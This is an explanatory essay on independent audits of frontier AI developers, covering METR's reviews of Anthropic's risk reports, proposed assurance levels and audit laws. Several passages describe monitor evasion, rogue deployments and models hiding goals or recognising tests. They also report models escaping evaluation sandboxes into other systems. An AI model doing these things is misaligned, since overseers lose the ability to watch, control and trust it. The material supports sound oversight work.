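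In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, and anyone can retrain them, so OpenAI had first studied how dangerous the model might become if it were retrained for harmful purposes. It asked outside experts whether that study was sound. They read unpublished drafts and sent back criticisms and recommendations, but because they were judging OpenAI's method, they depended on its experiments. If OpenAI had retrained the model badly in a way the drafts did not reveal, the reviewers would probably have missed it.

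### METR's review of a sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The work took about ten weeks, from August 20 to October 28.

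METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic withheld from the public, along with an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR would otherwise have had to take on trust, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a problem because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not need access to the model's weights for this follow-up.

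METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. The three significant issues are that the model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, that it might recognise tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or corrupt training data. METR thought none of these changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm, a reason that gets weaker with every new model.

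The review relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to report. METR ran no new tests of the models and could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for how much computing had gone into each model. METR wanted to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but conducted only one such interview. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication but made no changes.

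### Four risks and three lenses

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers. He and more than 40 co-authors published a proposal under which auditors would cover four kinds of risk.

- Misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development.
- Unintended behaviour, as when an agent permanently deletes files that nobody asked it to delete.
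- Failures of information security, including theft of a model's weights or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, which arise from how people relate to AI. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is one example.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little damage. This is a sensible check for familiar harms, but it cannot show whether the list covers catastrophes that have yet to happen. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

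Auditors would examine each risk through three "lenses". The first covers models and systems, including filters, standing instructions and security controls. The second covers computing hardware, partly because unexplained use could reveal an undisclosed training run. The third, governance, covers who can approve or stop a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Examining governance also helps auditors judge how far to trust the company's documents. For example, a test report deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on the release date.

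### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company because an auditor can be right about one part and still mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. The examples here concern the office agent's developer.

- Portfolio blindness. The auditor examines the product that customers use, but the developer's support staff have an internal version that can read every customer's mail.
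- Configuration drift. The auditor tests the filter at its strictest setting. A customer later complains about blocked messages, and the developer relaxes it.
- Non-compositional safety. Each part works on its own but the whole fails, as with the calendar gap.
- Boundary mismatch. The agent is well defended against outsiders who talk to it, but the server that stores its memory is not. An intruder copies the notes without ever meeting the filter.

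All four audits could contain only true statements. The mistake lies in treating them as evidence about something the auditor did not examine.

This is a strong argument against testing models alone, but it does not fully establish that the company is the right unit to audit. Configuration drift and non-compositional safety are faults of a single system, so an architecture audit that covers live settings and connections could find both. Such an audit could miss portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch, because the office agent's auditor would have no reason to look at an internal tool or a storage server outside the agreed scope.

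### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more. The costs are rough estimates, and the readiness dates are those given in January 2026.

| Level | Main access | Duration | Can detect | Can miss | Cost | Expected readiness |
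|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; chain of thought; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
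| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; full safety cases; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
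| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can, such as rival governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

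Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a judgement on their own organisation's work, but the description fits because METR examined a defined question with limited documents and relied heavily on the company's answers.

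### Two audits of the office agent

The levels are designed for companies that train their own frontier models. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a business further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. With that reservation, the first two levels might look like this for the office agent.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 14, on the developer's test server, over three weeks. We sent requests with the filter on and off, read the architecture diagram and interviewed two managers. | Versions 14 to 17, on the test server and at three customers we selected, over four months. We read the code of the filter and permission check, extracted the list of channels from the running system, and interviewed engineers and support staff. |
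| Exclusions | Source code, customers' installations and the training of the rented model. | Other customers, the developer's other products and the training of the rented model. |
| Conclusion | Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the filter lets salary figures out through the channels the developer listed. | In version 14 the filter did not scan calendar invitations. In version 17 it scans every outgoing channel at the three customers. We repeated 59 logged tests with the same results, and the developer followed its release rule for all three updates. |
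| A change that voids it | The next monthly model, which may phrase salary figures in a way the filter does not recognise. | A new setting that lets customers switch the filter off. |

The auditor reached the AAL-1 conclusion honestly but missed the calendar gap by accepting the developer's list of channels. An AAL-1 auditor could still ask for the list that the running system produces, because the levels describe only the minimum a reader can count on.

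The AAL-2 conclusion can remain valid after a routine model update that passes the tests in the change plan, because it also covers how the developer approves updates. The conclusion provides little information about a fourth customer with different settings.

### Assessments in 2026

METR continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It admitted that it would have been less confident without the evidence from weeks of public use with no major incident, which is useful but unavailable before a release.

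In May METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. If the audit report had stated only the conclusion, readers would not have learned how weak the company's argument was.

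Later that month METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Over one month, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chain of thought, and to information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop.

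Some of the evidence came from an exercise that closely resembles an architecture audit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard because they plan in a chain of thought that a monitor can read. This conclusion holds only if the monitor can access the chain of thought, which an auditor can check in the architecture.

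In October, METR and Redwood Research completed a three-week on-site examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring and found serious gaps, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026).

In the longest of these assessments, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

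METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know that they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR disagreed publicly about a threshold that matters to Anthropic, even though it worked closely with the company and depended on it for access.

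### What became of the readiness dates

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and better ways to protect secrets. The assessments of 2026 have many elements of such an audit. METR's study of Anthropic's research lasted months and drew on internal data and interviews, but it addressed one question and did not examine the company's safeguards in general. The four-company assessment looked at companies instead of single models, but only for one month and one kind of risk. Neither is a complete AAL-2 audit, which would also cover security, misuse and the company's decisions about releases.

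AAL-3 looks very unlikely in early 2027. It requires authority to examine anything in the company, and assessors at OpenAI were still arguing over far less authority in December 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which earlier assessments often lacked.

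Critics said the access was much narrower than promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

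The restriction on conversations seriously limits an architecture audit. An engineer who remembers that calendar invitations bypass the filter may not be on the approved list, or may not want to mention it in front of a manager.

Six Apollo evaluators were supposed to spend four months at OpenAI. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the full scope of their assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The two sides evidently read the agreed scope differently after the work had begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, had already argued that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, while welcoming the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily.

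### Narrower reviews and internal audit

Developers have generally preferred narrower assessments. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published its first recommended practices for outside assessments, in which a developer chooses a particular claim or test and invites a specialist to check it or add to it. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which outside teams study a particular ability using methods they choose. The specialist can study the question in depth, and the developer reveals only what the question requires. But because the developer chooses the question, its internal tools may never be examined.

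Aidan Homewood, one of Brundage's co-authors, and other researchers have proposed compliance audits, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. But Brundage and colleagues observe that the frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An auditor can't verify a promise to apply "appropriate" protection, so the audits would work better if companies first made their promises more specific.

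A company can also examine itself through an internal audit department that reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining a permanent chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists for particular jobs. The internal auditors could see material too sensitive to share widely, and could follow up a problem months later without negotiating a new contract.

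Gomez and colleagues also compare three levels at which such a department could work.

| Level of audit | What it examines | How quickly the result goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards such as refusals work | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
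| Governance | Who decides, who can object and who can stop a release | Slowest | Low | Low |

An architecture audit belongs mostly in the middle row. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest a good reason to start there. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would be out of date after about a third of the year. But the permission check and the logs around a model usually change less often.

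Internal audit could also make an outside audit much better, because the outside auditor would start with several years of findings and could check whether the company had acted on them.

### The whole company or one architecture

The case for examining the whole company has become stronger as developers use their own unreleased models more. A review tied to a public release comes too late if the model has already spent months writing code inside the company. METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for risks from misaligned models than checks of a single model at release, and Brundage defends a similar view in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). An auditor who looks at the whole company can also choose which systems to examine, which makes it harder for the developer to present only its best one.

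This leaves little time for any one system. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, or roughly 27 person-weeks of work, on one question. If an auditor spread the same effort evenly over four kinds of risk and three lenses, each of the 12 combinations would get a little over two person-weeks. If the company had 20 systems, the auditor looking for unintended behaviour would have about half a day for each, which is too little to trace every outgoing channel of an agent.

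More auditors would help, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people worldwide to assess frontier AI. A short-staffed audit of a company would tend to focus on governance, which is the easiest part to examine and document. The auditor might confirm that a release committee meets as scheduled but miss a gap in a filter the committee approved.

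The two approaches can be combined. The auditor could list all the company's systems, including internal ones, and then pick two or three for a full architecture audit. At least one should be chosen at random, so that the company cannot predict it, and the others could be the ones with the widest permissions. The report would give a firm conclusion about the audited systems and a much weaker one about the rest. This is compatible with the position of Brundage and colleagues, who accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area as long as all the audits together cover the company.

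It would also make sense to review different parts at different intervals, as they suggest. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a new model or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor fast-changing settings continuously. For the office agent, an automatic alert whenever someone relaxes the filter would be more useful than an annual review.

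### Payment and independence

Philanthropies and AI companies currently pay for most outside assessment. In financial auditing, companies that choose and pay their own auditors have repeatedly received lenient audits. Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

- An insurer could pay, since it loses money if it underestimates a risk.
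- A regulator could pay from a common fund.
- Businesses that use the models in sensitive fields could share the cost.
- An industry body could collect a levy from all developers.

The insurer's incentive stops at the policy limit. If that limit is $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $100 million accident from a $10 billion one. The paper singles out insurers and regulators as especially promising payers, but two of its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which is in the insurance business. The Decoder lists the same company among AVERI's funders, along with employees of leading AI developers. These ties are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make the argument wrong.

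They hoped for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which companies pay their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. If the companies also pay these auditors, as hiring normally implies, the usual arrangement will be in place before anyone has tested the alternatives.

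Brundage and colleagues also want limits on personal and commercial ties. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose theirs. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a waiting period, and an audit firm should keep its consulting work separate. Few people understand these systems, and a strict waiting period could exclude many of them. A recent employee might instead do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

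Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. This would be awkward for frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm with six equal clients would receive about 17% of its income from each, so it would probably have to take on work outside frontier AI to stay below 15%.

Auditors can depend on developers for more than money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 11-week assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR acknowledges that several developers have given it similar help. It most needs access from them, which they can refuse next time.

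METR has been unusually open that its need for good working relationships with companies partly explains how it conducted its four-company assessment. Any participant could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the release of its information. METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier arrangements.

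A different source of funding would not have changed this, because the companies could still have refused to take part. An auditor is much harder to pressure if a company cannot turn it away, and that generally requires a law.

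## Laws and commitments that require outside audits, 2024 to December 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Much of the requirement's wording resembles a clause in a bill that California's governor had vetoed two years earlier.

### California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with the bill's safety section. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls and signed a report. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits, and an auditor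 who knowingly misrepresented something material would have broken the law.

This was a compliance audit, but it could have required a detailed examination of a system's design. The safety section required the developer to be able to shut a model down promptly. An auditor would have had to find out whether this safety function existed, and a useful audit would also have checked whether it worked. The section also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would have had to form some view of the risk itself.

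Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, rather than to its audit clause.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version also required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Large developers must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require audits either.

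### Outside evaluators in the European code of practice

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems that a notified body may have to assess. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

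That chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider tests the model for these risks before release. It also has qualified independent evaluators run their own tests, and describes the results in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

A provider can forgo outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the provider searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets providers benefit slightly if evaluators remain scarce.

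The code comes closer than any American law to requiring an outside examination before deployment, but the examination it calls for is an evaluation of the model. If the supplier of the office agent's language model signed the code, outside evaluators might test whether the model can help plan a cyberattack. They would have no reason to look at the office agent's filter or permission check, which belong to another company.

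### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The main addition to those laws is the audit requirement.

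The clause-by-clause reading below uses the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, the version the Senate sent to the House. Its main terms match those of the signed law as described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both require a yearly compliance audit from January 1, 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million, and both set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The two versions may differ on when other duties begin. The engrossed bill requires developers to have a framework from the same day they must have it audited, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that most of the law takes effect a year earlier.

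The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The office agent's developer rents its model, so it would never need an audit under this law, but its supplier probably would. The framework only has to address catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. A leaked salary table would not qualify. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software counts only if the model materially contributed.

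### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois law requires an audit of the developer's compliance with section 10. The clause doesn't mention testing a model, so DLA Piper (2026) is misleading when it calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models".

Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and make no materially false statements about these matters.

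The section requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. So the developer judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the auditor checks whether the developer carried out that review as described.

How deep the audit goes therefore depends on what the developer chose to promise. Suppose the supplier's framework states that a classifier screens every answer for instructions on making biological weapons, but the supplier also sells a cheaper service that processes requests overnight and skips the classifier. This is the same kind of gap as in the calendar example, with much higher stakes. Because the framework covers "every answer", an auditor has good grounds to trace each route by which answers leave the servers, and the overnight service would be a violation. If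 the supplier had promised only "appropriate safeguards across our products", the same gap might not break the promise.

A developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments to firm ones. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and journalists and researchers would notice if a firm promise became vague. It is unclear which pressure will be stronger. Several frameworks were already vague before developers could be fined over them, so publicity alone has not been enough to keep commitments firm.

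Because of the reference to "this Section", an auditor also doesn't have to check developers' duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (section 20). The bill is stricter about federal replacements for its own rules. A developer may comply with a designated federal law instead only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

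### Timing, access and independence

From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not tie it to a model's release. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues cite, and receives its first audit report in December 2028, customers will by then have used about three new models that no Illinois auditor had reported on. A developer must publish its own report on a new model before or at release, but the auditor checks that report afterwards.

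The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. It is unclear whether "materials" covers source code, a running system or conversations with staff. In the example of the overnight service, an auditor could plausibly argue that the code that sends answers to the classifier is necessary, because there is no other reliable way to check the word "every". An auditor would find it much harder to justify access to the model's weights or activations, because few promises in a framework concern them. The bill does not require the auditor to examine them, and it has no procedure for settling disputes about what is necessary.

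To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign confidentiality terms, and accept limits on copying material, removing it or taking notes. Most of these conditions resemble the secure room that Casper and colleagues suggested for white-box work. But an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to show later how she reached her conclusion.

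The bill has two rules to protect the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The bill sets no waiting period for people who move between the two and no limit on how many years the same firm may serve, and it does not explicitly ban a firm from auditing controls it helped design. A court might have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest".

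The bill requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules for auditing financial statements. They cover evidence and skepticism in detail but don't cover AI classifiers. The bill doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply. The audit firm must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring such specialists for the audit, as long as it has hired them before.

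### The report and the penalties

The audit report has to cover

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority
- the method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
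- the lead auditor's signature.

The recommendations concern compliance, so the report has no obvious place for an auditor to say that the framework itself is dangerously weak, though a bold auditor might say so in the assessment of internal controls. The report does not have to list the systems and versions examined or what was excluded, though a good description of the method would include both.

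Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. It may apply the same redactions if the state asks for access to the report. But the bill exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit.

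Only the attorney general can sue. A developer can be fined for having no audit, making a false statement or breaking its framework, but a critical audit report is not a violation and doesn't delay any release. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second of their four assurance levels to cost. The fine alone would therefore hardly persuade a reluctant company to pay for a thorough audit. Publicity may matter more. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, and a company would find it awkward to explain to customers why an auditor would not confirm its safety claims.

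### Proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would go further than Illinois by having licensed verifiers assess adequacy as well as compliance. In the overnight service example, a verifier could accept that the phrase "appropriate safeguards" was literally true and still report that leaving a whole service unscreened was inadequate.

Without detailed criteria for frontier AI, a developer could reasonably complain that it had followed every written rule and then failed on one person's opinion. But the Illinois approach also relies on judgement, and leaves it to the developer, who has more at stake. Licensing verifiers would somewhat improve the quality of their opinions, because the licensing authority could withdraw licences from those who approved everything.

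Three later proposals, none of them law, would give the job of auditing largely to the government: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

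Requiring approval before release would fix the timing problem in Illinois, since the developer would have to wait for the result. The examination would be an architecture audit only if the regulator examined the filters, tools and permissions around the model. Most government testers so far have mainly tested what models can do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

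The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers.

1. The company sets up controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
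2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The third layer sets a better test than the Illinois law. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, while an auditor under the accord checks whether the controls work, and would therefore count a classifier that skips the overnight service as a failure even if the company's framework allowed it. The part about hacking also concerns architecture. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.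 An auditor investigating such a case would start with the test environment's network connections and would not need to know much about the model.

But the accord creates no legal duty, though its text says the measures might one day become law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

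The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets companies choose between two different kinds of review. An evaluator who tests whether a model can write malicious code has not assessed whether the company's controls work, although the company might present the result as such an assessment.

In early December the White House announced that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company that hires one by December 31 has met that requirement even if the first audit report comes out years later.

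The accord will not exempt a company from the Illinois audit. The engrossed bill accepts a federal substitute only if that substitute requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's own. The accord is voluntary, so it does not meet this condition.

### How the mandates compare

| Measure | Object | Criterion | Timing | Auditor's access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer's compliance | The bill's safety duties, including a working shutdown | Yearly from 2026 | Unredacted materials as needed | The attorney general could have sued |
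| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No required audit | None for an auditor | None for an auditor | None guaranteed | Fines for breaking the developer's other duties |
| EU code of practice | The model | Four systemic risks | Before release, with two exceptions | Adequate for the tests | The provider may struggle to show that it complies with the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028, not tied to a release | Materials reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
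| Federal proposals (not law) | Developers and advanced models | Compliance and adequacy in the June draft; government evaluations in the three later ones | Before release in the MONITOR Act | Evaluators inside the company in the SAFE AI Act | Under the three later ones, the government could block a dangerous model |
| White House accord | The developer's controls | Whether the controls work | Auditor hired by the end of 2026, with no date for a report | Left to the company and its auditor | None in law |

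No measure in force requires an examination of the whole system before release. The European code applies before release but covers only the model, and the accord covers the controls around the model but sets no deadline for results. The most useful single change to the Illinois law for architecture audits would probably be to require the framework to list every route by which a model's output leaves the company's systems and the safeguards on each. The existing compliance audit would then have to check those routes and safeguards, without anyone first having to agree on what counts as adequate.

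### Auditors before standards

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has made the most detailed public criticism of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments but does not define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

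Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from such rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) is a commentary by an auditor who would also gain. It argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by cheaper, careless ones.

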